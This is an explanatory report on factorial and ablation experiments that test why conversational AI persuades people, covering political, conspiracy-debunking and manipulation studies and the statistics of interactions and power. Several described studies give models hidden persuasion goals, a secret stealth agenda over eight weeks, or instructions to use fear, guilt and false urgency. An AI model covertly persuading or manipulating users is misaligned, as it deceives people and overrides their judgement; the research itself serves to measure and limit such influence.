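# Factorial and ablation experiments on why AI persuades people

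## What is a mechanism of AI persuasion, and what can an experimenter vary?

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to write their own replies by training on vast amounts of text. When someone instructs such a model to argue for a position, people who talk with it tend to move towards that position. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 19 models and 707 British political issues. On average, a persuasive conversation shifted opinion by 9.4 percentage points (pp) on a scale from 0 to 100. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained among people who had talked with one of the models, GPT-4o.

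A mechanism of AI persuasion is the feature of a message or conversation, and the response it causes in the person, through which an AI changes a belief or a choice. A persuasive chat usually contains facts and figures, a rhetorical strategy, some warmth, replies fitted to what the person has said, and a lot of text delivered very fast. Any of these might persuade the person, alone or in combination. Researchers look for mechanisms by running experiments in which they vary some part of the conversation and randomly assign people to the different versions.

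### How a persuasion experiment runs

In the three experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 42,357 adults in the UK took part a total of 76,977 times. The procedure follows what has become the usual pattern. Participants first write a few sentences on what they would change about the world, so that the researchers can screen out people who type nonsense. They read a consent form, answer questions about their age, education and politics, and receive one policy at random, such as that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They then rate, from 0 to 100, how far they support the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reverse the "bad idea" rating and use all three ratings to measure the person's opinion. Participants also explain their opinion in their own words.

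Next a computer randomly assigns the participant to an arm, one of the combinations of settings the experimenters have prepared. In a persuasive arm, the model has hidden instructions to persuade the participant to support the policy without revealing this goal. The two exchange messages for two to ten turns; the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards the participant answers the same three questions again. They also rate whether they enjoyed the conversation, learned a lot, heard strong arguments and felt understood. A debrief then explains the purpose of the study.

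People in the control group do the same things, but their chat is about a neutral topic, such as dogs, cats, or paper versus digital books. This control is needed because people's second answers differ from their first even when nobody has tried to persuade them. Someone who clicked carelessly the first time may be more careful the second time, and someone who has just written out their reasons may hold their view more firmly as a result. Spending nine minutes with an agreeable chatbot might also have some effect. Subtracting the control group's average from the persuaded group's average removes these effects and leaves the persuasive effect.

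The meaning of "effect" depends on the comparison group. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, investment and health supplements. Their comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of chatting, so the results measure the effect of a conversation relative to reading slanted text. In the health studies, people who talked with one version of the model were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who read the cards. The model may still have persuaded people, because the cards were unusually effective on that topic, as Akbulut and colleagues point out. A neutral chat would have been a less persuasive comparison.

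### What random assignment establishes

Suppose a participant gives 35 out of 100 to a proposal to close her city's centre to private cars. If she then talks with a model that argues for the proposal, she will rate it 48. If they talk about dogs instead, she will rate it 37, because answers vary a little when a question is repeated. Statisticians call these two later ratings her potential outcomes. The effect of the persuasive chat on her is the 11-point difference between them, not the 13-point rise from her first rating. No experiment can observe that difference, because she has only one of the two conversations.

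An experiment can estimate the average of such gaps over many people. Write Y<sub>i</sub>(1) for the rating that person *i* would give after assignment to the persuasive arm, and Y<sub>i</sub>(0) for the rating the same person would give after assignment to the control arm. For N people, the average treatment effect is

$$\text{ATE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\,\right]$$

One of the two terms is missing for every person, but random assignment makes it possible to estimate the average effect. Because chance alone decides who gets which chat, the people in the two arms do not differ systematically in age, party, stubbornness or anything else, including things nobody measured. The control group's average rating can therefore stand in for the average the persuaded group would have given after a neutral chat. The difference between the two averages estimates the ATE, with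 a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also adjust for each person's first rating, which narrows the margin further.

Dropout can bias the comparison between arms if one arm loses more people than another, or a different sort of person. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left those experiments after assignment and before their final rating, with some sign that the rate differed between arms. The researchers repeated their analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results held.

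Random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to an arm, which can be far from the effect of being argued with. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot had secret instructions over the eight weeks to argue against the person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. In this stealth arm, the subject never came up for 40% of people. Assignment to the arm moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). A separate group used the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Assignment to that conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations.

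Missed exposure accounts for little of this tenfold gap. If the stealth instruction had no effect on people who never saw a mention of basic income, its effect on the 60% who did see one was about 0.06 (0.034 divided by 0.6), still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The rest of the gap presumably comes from how the model mentioned the policy, since it was told to do so in passing and at most once in a relevant session. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments measure the effect of a persuasive conversation given that one takes place. This helps researchers find mechanisms, because they can't compare the ingredients of a conversation that never happens, but it makes the percentages in this literature poor forecasts of a chatbot's effect on an electorate.

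### The chain from instruction to belief

We can divide what happens between the assignment and the second rating into four links, each of which researchers observe in a different way.

| Link | Examples | How researchers get at it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Use evidence", "listen first", a cap on message length | They write it and assign it at random |
| Realised features | Claims made, words written, warmth shown | They count or code them in the transcript |
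| The person's response | Learning, trust, feeling understood | They ask the person afterwards |
| Belief or choice | A second rating, a donation, a signature | They record it |

Experimenters usually randomise only the instruction. The realised features, meaning what the model did in the conversation, depend on how the model interprets the instruction and on the person it is talking to. A sceptic who keeps asking for sources will draw out more facts than someone who agrees at once, so the number of facts in a transcript partly depends on the participant.

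The nurse's conversation shows how hard the features are to separate. Suppose the model's only style instruction is to rely on evidence. She types that the last bus leaves before her shift ends and that she won't be walking home at three in the morning. In a 250-word reply, the model grants that her worry about getting home is reasonable. It reports that two similar cities kept their night buses running after they closed their centres, and gives passenger numbers. It adds that the proposal exempts hospital staff on night shifts, then moves on to air quality, ambulance times and shop takings. After this reply, her rating goes up.

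The instruction mentioned only evidence, but the reply also contains empathy and tailoring, and it is long. The sentence about the exemption makes the effects of these ingredients especially hard to separate. It states a checkable fact, answers her particular objection, and shows her that the objection registered, so an experimenter who deleted it to remove evidence would also remove some tailoring and some empathy. Real instructions often ask for several things at once. The "information" instruction that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used told the model to lead with data and research findings, and also to use analogies, deal with misconceptions, build a logical case in preference to an emotional one, and respond to what the user said. An instruction like this, which changes several realised features at once, is a bundled treatment.

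*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with elite competitive debaters and took measurements at every link in the mechanism. One arm held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and typing speed. This cut the average message from 294 words to 55 and raised the average wait for a reply from under a second to 92 seconds. The number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. On 0–100 scales, people's sense of having learned a lot fell by 11.8 points and their sense of being understood by 6.8. The persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points.

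People were randomly assigned to the restricted AI, so the restriction caused all of those changes, but the experiment does not establish that one change caused the next. The AI may have lost its 4.2 points because it made 25 fewer claims, because it replied slowly, or because its shorter messages seemed less expert for reasons that have little to do with facts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues favour the first explanation and have further evidence for it, but they say their data cannot show why a larger number of claims goes with more persuasion. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a given person is open to. People might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the items on it.

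### Three questions under one "why"

Asking why an AI persuades people can mean asking which instruction makes it more persuasive, which feature of the conversation causes the difference, or which psychological process leads people to change their minds. Researchers and journalists often confuse these questions, but evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that the information instruction moved opinion by 10.60 pp and a bare instruction to be persuasive by 8.34 pp. Because they assigned the instructions at random, the difference is an effect of the wording, which is all a developer needs to know to choose between the two.

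To learn which feature made the difference, an experimenter has to change one feature while holding the others constant, for example by switching several ingredients on and off independently (a factorial design) or by removing one ingredient from a treatment that works (an ablation). Otherwise it is easy to credit the wrong feature. Akbulut and colleagues gave two versions of their model the same hidden goal. They told one to use manipulative cues such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. They told the other not to deceive, and did not mention the cues. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Yet in those conversations the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them. In finance and health, the manipulative version did better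 on some measures. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than measuring one, but if the cues were the main cause of persuasion, tripling the share of replies that used them should have produced a clear difference.

The psychological question is even harder, because experimenters cannot randomly assign trust or a sense of learning. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment with 407 people that independently varied whether the assistant framed its message around the person's interests and background, and whether it was warm. People who trusted the assistant more were also more persuaded by it, but the analysis found no sign that either feature worked by raising trust. The link between trust and persuasion could mean that trusting people are easier to persuade. With about a hundred people for each combination of settings, the experiment could have missed a small effect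 through trust. Mediation analysis, the method used to test for such an effect, also relies on assumptions that random assignment does not guarantee.

### Why the answer matters

Much of the worry about persuasive AI concerns particular techniques. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues name two that people fear: using personal data to fit arguments to individuals, and making false or misleading claims. A third is emotional pressure, which includes several of the cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted. Keeping voters' profiles out of a model makes it less persuasive only if the profiles were contributing to its persuasion, and banning appeals to fear does so only if the fear was moving people. Fact-checking a model's output makes it less persuasive only if the false claims were moving people in a way that true ones would not, though there are other good reasons to want the claims to be true.

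Some safeguards don't need a theory of the mechanism. The debater experiment randomised limits on the AI's length and speed, so a platform that imposed the same limits could expect less persuasion in similar text chats, whatever the psychology behind it. The platform would also know roughly how much influence would remain, because the restricted AI still persuaded about as well as elite debaters whom the researchers had coached using the unrestricted AI that had earlier beaten them.

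## How do factorial and ablation designs separate one ingredient from another?

An experimenter who changes one ingredient of a conversation and holds the others constant still has to decide what the rest of the conversation contains. Evidence might be more or less persuasive when the model has already built rapport with the person, so the measured effect of evidence may depend on whether the experiment includes rapport.

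### Four ways to arrange the arms

Researchers might want to know what evidence contributes when the model from the earlier example argues for closing a city's centre to private cars. The simplest design adds one ingredient to a baseline. In one arm, the model is instructed only to persuade. In the other, the same model is also instructed to use evidence. The difference in persuasion between the two arms is the effect of evidence by itself.

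An ablation starts with the full treatment and removes one ingredient. One arm gets everything the researchers think makes the model persuasive, including evidence and rapport. Another arm gets the same treatment without the evidence, and the difference between the two arms shows how much less persuasive the treatment is without it. This design suits questions about safeguards, since a platform that wants to restrain a persuasive system has to take something away from it.

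Researchers can also compare several persuasion strategies with a single control group. For example, one model relies on evidence, another tells stories, and a third appeals to moral values. This is a natural way to rank the strategies, and it needs fewer participants than giving each strategy its own control group. But nobody receives two strategies together, so the design can't show how they combine. The models also tend to differ in more than the strategy they were assigned, as when one that tells stories probably quotes fewer figures too.

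A full factorial design tests every combination of ingredients. Two ingredients that are each on or off give four cells (a 2×2), and five give thirty-two. *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) traces the design to Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates, who developed it in the 1930s for experiments in agriculture. In a 2×2, each participant has four potential ratings, one per cell, and the experiment measures only one of them. Two of the cells form the add-one comparison and the other two form the ablation, so a factorial experiment can make both comparisons and show whether their results agree.

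### A worked example

Suppose the experiment on the car-free centre produces these effects, in percentage points relative to a neutral chat. The numbers are invented.

| | No evidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No rapport | 2 | 8 |
| Rapport | 3 | 12 |

Evidence is worth 6 points when the researchers add it to the bare model (8 minus 2), and 9 points when they remove it from the full version (12 minus 3). Its main effect is the average of the two. The interaction is the difference between them:

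$$\text{Main effect of evidence} = \frac{(8-2)+(12-3)}{2} = 7.5$$

$$\text{Interaction} = (12-3)-(8-2) = 3$$

Rapport adds 1 point without evidence and 4 points with it, so its main effect is the average, 2.5. The interaction is again 3 (4 minus 1), because "rapport makes evidence work better" and "evidence makes rapport work better" describe the same four numbers.

The share of the effect attributed to evidence depends on whether researchers remove ingredients or add them. In an ablation, removing evidence lowers the effect by 9 points and removing rapport lowers it by 4. These losses sum to 13, although the two ingredients together add only 10 to the bare model (12 minus 2). The extra 3 points are the interaction, which disappears when researchers remove either ingredient, so the sum counts it twice. Adding evidence alone to the bare model raises the effect by 6 points, and adding rapport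 alone raises it by 1. These gains sum to only 7 because neither includes the interaction.

So evidence accounts for 90% of what the ingredients add according to the ablation, 60% according to the add-one design, and 75% according to the main effects. If we divide by the full 12 points, which include the bare model's 2, the shares are 75%, 50% and 62.5%. All of these figures are calculated correctly. The main effects sum to 10 only because averaging splits the 3-point interaction evenly between the two ingredients. That split is a convention, so we can't use it to determine which ingredient produced the extra 3 points.

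Ingredients can also duplicate each other. Suppose that evidence alone gives 8 points, rapport alone gives 7, and both give 9. Removing evidence lowers the effect by only 2 points and removing rapport by only 1, even though together they add 7 points to the bare model's 2. Someone who ran only the ablations might conclude that neither matters much. A small drop in an ablation can mean that the ingredient is weak or that something else in the conversation makes up for its absence.

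Main effects depend on how often the other settings occur. The 7.5 in the first example is the average effect of evidence when half of the conversations have rapport. If nine in ten had it, the average would be 8.7 (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6), and if one in ten had it, 6.3. Experimenters usually choose equal shares to make the estimates precise, not to match how common rapport is among real chatbots. For someone worried about a commercial assistant that is warm to everyone, the effect with rapport, 9, is probably more useful than the average.

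### How many people it takes

An experiment estimates some of these quantities much more precisely than others. Suppose that N people divide equally among the four cells, and that ratings within a cell have a standard deviation of σ. The average of n people's ratings then has a standard error (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) of σ/√n. A main effect compares one half of the sample with the other half, so

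$$SE_{\text{main}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The interaction is a difference of differences. It uses four averages, each from only a quarter of the sample, and the errors of all four accumulate:

$$SE_{\text{interaction}} = \sqrt{4\times\frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With 1,000 people and a σ of 15 points, the standard error is 0.95 pp for a main effect, 1.90 pp for the interaction, and 1.34 pp for a comparison between two single cells, such as evidence alone against neither ingredient. A σ of 15 is realistic, since the standard errors of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues imply about that spread after adjusting for people's first ratings.

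A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. If the estimates matched the invented table exactly, the researchers would report a main effect of 7.5 points for evidence, give or take 1.9, and an interaction of 3 points, give or take 3.7. They would be sure that evidence works but would have little idea whether rapport increases its effect.

For main effects, though, the factorial design needs fewer participants, because each one counts towards both estimates. A three-arm experiment with a bare baseline, evidence alone and rapport alone would need 500 people per arm, or 1,500 in total, to estimate each ingredient's effect with a standard error of 0.95. The factorial needs 1,000. This smaller sample gives that precision only for the average effect of 7.5 points, not for the 6 points that evidence adds by itself.

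The statistician Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) is the standard warning about interactions. Suppose an interaction is half the size of the main effect. Its standard error is twice the main effect's, so its ratio of effect to error is a quarter as large. Matching the main effect's ratio requires cutting the interaction's standard error to a quarter. This takes 4², or 16, times as many people, because standard errors shrink in proportion to the square root of the sample size.

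Researchers often plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Reaching 80% power requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors. In the same experiment, an interaction half that size is only 0.7 of its own standard error, and the power to detect it is 10%. Gelman's simulation shows that when such interactions do reach significance, their estimated size is, on average, more than three times their true size.

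The figure of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction relative to the main effect. In Gelman's default case, a treatment has an effect of 15 in one group and 25 in another, so the average effect is 20 and the interaction is 10. If the effects were 10 and 30, the interaction would need 4 times the sample that the main effect needs. If they were 0 and 40, it would need no more than the main effect does. A researcher who thinks that evidence works *only* after the model has built rapport can therefore test that with a fairly small sample. One who thinks that rapport makes evidence slightly more effective, as in the invented table, needs 25 times the main effect's sample, because the interaction in that table is only 0.4 times the main effect.

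*Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives the corresponding total sample sizes for medical trials with main effects of 0.3 standard deviations. A trial needs 664 people to detect an interaction twice as large as the main effects, 2,656 to detect one of equal size, and 10,624 to detect one half as large.

The factor of 16 also depends on how the main effect is defined. It falls to 8 if "main effect" means the effect in the baseline group, as some regression software presents it, because that effect is itself harder to estimate. In AI experiments, the required sample size goes up because models don't always follow instructions. If each of two instructions produces its ingredient in 80% of conversations, independently of the other, the measured interaction shrinks to 64% of its true size, because both instructions have to work at once.

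### Finding interactions that aren't there, and losing ones that are

Researchers whose samples are too small to test an interaction properly often check instead whether each effect is significant on its own. In the invented table, rapport adds 4 points when the model also uses evidence and 1 point when it doesn't. With 1,000 people, the 4-point effect would be significant and the 1-point effect would not, but that doesn't show that rapport works only alongside evidence. That claim requires a test of the difference between the two effects, which is 3 points with a standard error of 1.90 and a p-value of about .11 (the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no interaction).

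The research-methods blog Data Colada lists this mistake among the reasons why so many underpowered studies seem to find interactions. It also calculates the sample size a follow-up needs. Suppose a first study compares two cells with 100 people in total and finds an effect, and researchers then run a 2×2 to test whether another factor weakens it. If that factor cuts the effect by 70%, the second study needs 800 people in total to have the same power as the first.

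The opposite mistake is to leave the interaction out. Economists call a regression with all the interactions a long model and one without them a short model. *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2025) examined 27 factorial experiments published in leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017, 19 of which used the short model. When the interactions were put back, more than half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

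In the invented table, the true effect of adding rapport to a bare model is 1 point, and the direct comparison estimates it with a standard error of 1.34. With equal cells, the short model instead estimates rapport's main effect, which is 2.5 points, with a standard error of 0.95. That looks like solid evidence that rapport persuades, but the estimate is larger and more precise because it averages in people who also received evidence.

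Researchers can't safely test the interaction first and drop it if it isn't significant. An experiment with 1,000 people would detect this 3-point interaction only about 35% of the time, so they would usually drop a real interaction. When they did, their 95% interval for the effect of rapport on a bare model would contain the true effect only about 65% of the time. The short model does have more power if the interactions are zero, as Muralidharan and colleagues point out, but a weak test can't establish that they are.

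The 2.5 is still valid as a main effect. A researcher who decided in advance to estimate the average over conversations with and without evidence, and who reports the 2.5 as that average, does not need to correct it.

### The Levers experiments

The three experiments in *The levers of political persuasion*, which ran between December 2024 and May 2025, combine most of these designs. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each person's issue, and then several features of the AI:

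| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 29,560 | 27,605 | 19,812 |
| Models | 13, from a tiny Qwen model to GPT-4o | Two Llama models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 |
| Training for persuasion | None | Fine-tuning and reward modelling (Llama); reward modelling only (GPT) | Reward modelling on or off |
| Prompt | One of eight strategies | One of eight, with exceptions | One of eight strategies |
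| Personalisation | On or off | On or off | On or off |
| Format | Conversation or static message | Conversation | Conversation or static message |

The third study shows why a factorial design is useful at this scale. Four models, with and without reward modelling, eight prompts, and personalisation on or off make 128 combinations. About 17,800 people had a persuasive conversation, so the average combination had only about 140 people, and those with Grok-3 had about 60. Comparing two combinations of that size would reveal very little. But all 17,800 people talked to a model either with or without reward modelling, so the researchers could estimate the average effect of reward modelling with a standard error of 0.24 percentage points.

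The eight prompts are alternative arms, which raises the problem of multiple testing. Seven prescribe a strategy, such as storytelling or giving information, and each is compared with the eighth, the basic prompt, which just tells the model to be as persuasive as it can. If none of the strategies made any difference and the seven comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The comparisons aren't quite independent, because chance variation in the shared basic-prompt group shifts all seven, but the risk is roughly that large.

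A common remedy is Holm's procedure. It ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with .05 divided by the number of tests, the next with .05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. In the third study, six of the seven strategies differ from the basic prompt at the ordinary .05 level. Four of the six have p-values below .001 and pass. The debate-style prompt narrowly passes, with a p-value of .014 against a threshold of .017. The prompt that stresses what other people think did 0.91 points worse than the basic prompt, but this difference fails the test because its p-value of .049 is above the threshold of .025.

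The other studies support this. Averaged over all of them, the debate prompt beats the basic one by 1.26 points (p < .001), while the difference for the social-norms prompt is 0.04 points (p = .854). A p-value of .049, from one test out of seven, is weak evidence that the social-norms prompt does worse with the models in the third study, though it might.

### Fine-tuning and reward modelling

The second study includes a standard 2×2 design whose two factors are ways of training a model to persuade. One is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on chosen examples so that it learns to imitate them. Hackenburg and colleagues took conversations from the first study, excluding those with weaker models, and predicted each person's final opinion from their initial opinion and background. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the final opinion most exceeded the prediction, and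 fine-tuned on 9,270 of these.

Reward modelling leaves the model that talks to participants unchanged. The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict, from a partial conversation, how persuasive the full conversation would be. At each turn the talking model drafted 12 replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive.

The researchers applied neither method, one, or both to a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a large one with 405 billion. These are the effects relative to the control group, in percentage points:

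| | Llama 8B | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.93 | 7.64 |
| Fine-tuning only | 6.72 | 7.81 |
| Reward modelling only | 8.97 | 9.76 |
| Both | 9.07 | 9.93 |

Across the 19,337 people in these cells, reward modelling had a main effect of +2.32 pp (p < .001) and fine-tuning had a main effect of +0.26 pp (p = .230). The estimated interaction was −0.26 pp (p = .558). Its standard error was 0.44, twice the 0.22 of the main effects, as the formulas predict.

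The main effect of reward modelling also depends on the mix of models. From the table, it is about 2.7 points for the small Llama and 2.1 for the large one. The pooled effect of 2.32 is closer to 2.1 because the researchers gave the large model to two-thirds of the people. Their supplement also reports an effect of 2.45 from the regression that includes the interaction. This is the effect of reward modelling on models without fine-tuning, so it corresponds to the 6 in the invented example, while 2.32 corresponds to the 7.5.

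The interaction between fine-tuning and reward modelling was not significant (p = .558), but the two methods may still affect each other. The 95% interval for the interaction runs from −1.11 to +0.60 points. This rules out fine-tuning cancelling the benefit of reward modelling, which would take an interaction of about −2.45, but fine-tuning could still reduce that benefit by a point or increase it by half a point. Even with more than 19,000 people, the experiment had 80% power only for interactions of about 1.2 points or more. The result is precise enough for a developer deciding whether to add reward modelling to a fine-tuned model, because reward modelling helps at every value in the interval. It provides little evidence about whether the two methods teach a model the same techniques.

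One possible reason for the weak fine-tuning result is the choice of training examples. When someone's opinion moved further than predicted after a conversation, the conversation may have included an unusually good argument, or the person may have been unusually receptive. Training on conversations that worked because the person was receptive wouldn't teach a model much.

A more basic problem is that the arms with and without fine-tuning also differ in their prompts. According to the supplement, the models without fine-tuning received one of the eight prompts at random, while the fine-tuned models received no strategy prompt. The +0.26 is therefore the combined effect of adding fine-tuning and removing the prompts. In that study, the eight prompts, including the basic one, averaged roughly half a point better than the basic prompt alone. If a fine-tuned model without a strategy prompt behaves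 like one with the basic prompt, the gain from fine-tuning alone might be around 0.7 points, which is still well below the gain from reward modelling. The interaction is ambiguous for the same reason.

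## What happens when the AI is stopped from using facts?

The best-known ablations in this field remove factual evidence from a persuasive conversation, and they began as an attempt to explain a result about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it with evidence tailored to each person's account. Belief fell by about 20%, and the drop was still there two months later.

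Many psychologists had assumed that no brief intervention could weaken conspiracy beliefs, least of all one that only presents counterevidence, because they thought these beliefs served emotional or social needs. But a conversation full of evidence can persuade people for other reasons. Participants may have deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, or softened because it discussed their belief politely and at length. The 2024 experiments compared the persuasive conversation only with a chat about an unrelated topic, so they couldn't separate these effects from the effect of the evidence.

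### The 2026 correction

In June 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while the editors look into them. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, writes that the journal did so because the screening criteria in the paper didn't match those in the analysis code, and because an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that none of the findings would change. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told the same outlet that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

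The researchers posted corrected data in September 2026, in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. With the screening fixed, the first experiment has 748 people and the second has 1,346. The main analyses use the 2,044 who gave ratings both before and after the conversation. The reduction is still about 20%, and it still persists at two months and occurs in people with entrenched beliefs. Belief in conspiracies that the conversation never mentioned also still drops, by a smaller amount.

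### Removing one ingredient at a time

The first experiment in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) had 1,290 US adults, who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at 81.8 out of 100 on average before the conversation. One arm repeated the 2024 treatment with a GPT-4 model, and each of the other seven changed one feature of that treatment. The last column adjusts for people's first ratings, so it doesn't exactly match the differences between the falls in belief.

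| Arm | What the researchers changed | People | Fall in belief (95% interval) | Difference from baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 333 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) | – |
| Just-the-Facts | Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Concise | Told the AI to keep replies as short as it could | 137 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
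| Overt | Told people that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Adversarial | Presented the conversation as a debate | 131 | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| Abstracted Summary | Left people's own evidence out of the statement they rated | 164 | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| Belief-First | Took the first rating before people set out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
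| No Facts | Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

The Overt arm tests whether people had deferred to a machine they thought was neutral. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes a related experiment in which AI arguments reduced conspiracy belief even among people who thought they were talking to a human expert. The Abstracted Summary and Belief-First arms test whether the effect comes from how the researchers measured belief. An AI writes the statement that participants rate and often includes their own evidence in it, so someone could lower their rating because they no longer accepted one of their reasons, while believing the theory as firmly as before. Neither change to the measurement clearly reduced the effect.

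In the No Facts arm, the model still told people that their theory was false, but it was instructed not to use evidence, counterargument or reasoning to show it. Among people who began above the midpoint of the belief scale, 5.7% ended below it, compared with 16.5% in the baseline arm.

The 2025 preprint of *Just the facts*, with 1,297 people, reported a null effect in this arm. The full version finds a small but statistically significant effect of 3.8 points (p = .003), so the model may have persuaded people a little without facts. Some of that effect may be drift, because people could take part only if they rated their belief at 50 or more, and people selected for high ratings tend to give slightly lower ones the second time. This experiment had no neutral chat to measure the drift, but in a second one, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who talked about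 pets, firefighters or the medical system. Subtracting 1.4 from both arms of the first experiment leaves 2.4 points without facts and 9.5 with them, which means that the ban on facts and reasoning removed about three-quarters of the effect. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different people and models.

The second experiment also replaced the conversation with a single message that answered the person's stated reasons. Belief fell by 11.8 points after the message and by 14.6 after the full conversation. The message's effect relative to the neutral chat was an estimated 79% of the full conversation's, with an interval from 58% to 101%.

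The correction to the 2024 paper doesn't affect any of these estimates, because both experiments recruited their own participants. Costello and colleagues reused the 2024 data only in two side analyses of who is easiest to persuade. One of these analyses pools three experiments and finds a larger effect among people who trust AI more, though even people whose trust was one standard deviation below average moved by 10.7 points.

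### How much "robust" rules out

*Just the Facts* describes the debunking effect as robust to every change except the removal of facts. How strong a claim this is depends on how small a loss the experiment could have detected. The baseline interval implies that individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of about 21 points. If the 1,290 people had divided equally among the eight arms, with about 161 in each, the standard error of a difference between two arms would be

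$$SE = 21\sqrt{\frac{1}{161}+\frac{1}{161}} \approx 2.3$$

The 95% interval would extend 4.6 points either side of the estimate, and 80% power would require a true difference of about 6.6 points. The researchers put 333 people in the baseline arm, which is used in every comparison, and this lowered the standard error slightly, to about 2.2. They calculated that they had 80% power only for differences of 6 to 7 points, or 53% to 63% of the baseline effect. Removing an ingredient responsible for a third of the effect would have produced a significant result only about four times in ten.

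To show that two arms are equivalent, a researcher has to choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit in either direction. If the limit is 2 points, none of the six intervals for the "robust" arms comes close to fitting. The Just-the-Facts arm could have lost up to 3.7 points, a third of the effect, and the Overt arm up to 6.1, more than half. Getting an interval of plus or minus 2 points would require about 850 people in each arm.

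Costello and colleagues report Bayes factors of between 4 and 9 in favour of no difference, meaning that the data are four to nine times likelier if there is no difference than if there is one of the sizes they considered plausible beforehand. That is decent evidence against large differences and weak evidence against small ones. For each of the six arms, they also estimate a probability of at least 97% that it keeps at least half of the baseline effect. This is a claim of equivalence, though with a generous margin. Any one of those features is therefore unlikely to account for most of the effect, but several of them could each contribute a point or two.

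The No Facts arm still differs from the others when they are compared directly. Belief fell by 9.1 points in Overt, the weakest of the other arms, a drop 5.3 points (±4.1) larger than in the No Facts arm.

### The same removal with voters

Conspiracy theories are an unusual target because most of the good evidence is on one side. In *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried a similar ablation on elections. They had chatbots argue for one of the two main candidates before the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election and the 2025 Polish presidential election. According to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, the standard instruction told the model to be positive, respectful and fact-based, to use analogies and to build rapport.

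In Canada and Poland, the researchers also tested a version of the chatbot barred from citing facts and data. The persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Waldron puts the full effect on opposition voters at about 10 points in both countries, so a loss of 78% would leave a little over 2 points. Neither account gives a margin of error, and the gap between the two countries could be chance. But the losses are similar to the one in *Just the Facts*, even though the topic and outcome were different. The restricted chatbots could presumably still use politeness, analogies and rapport, but these didn't make up for the missing facts.

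### Does the evidence have to be true?

Someone in the middle of a chat can't easily check what the model tells them. They might respond to anything that looks like evidence.

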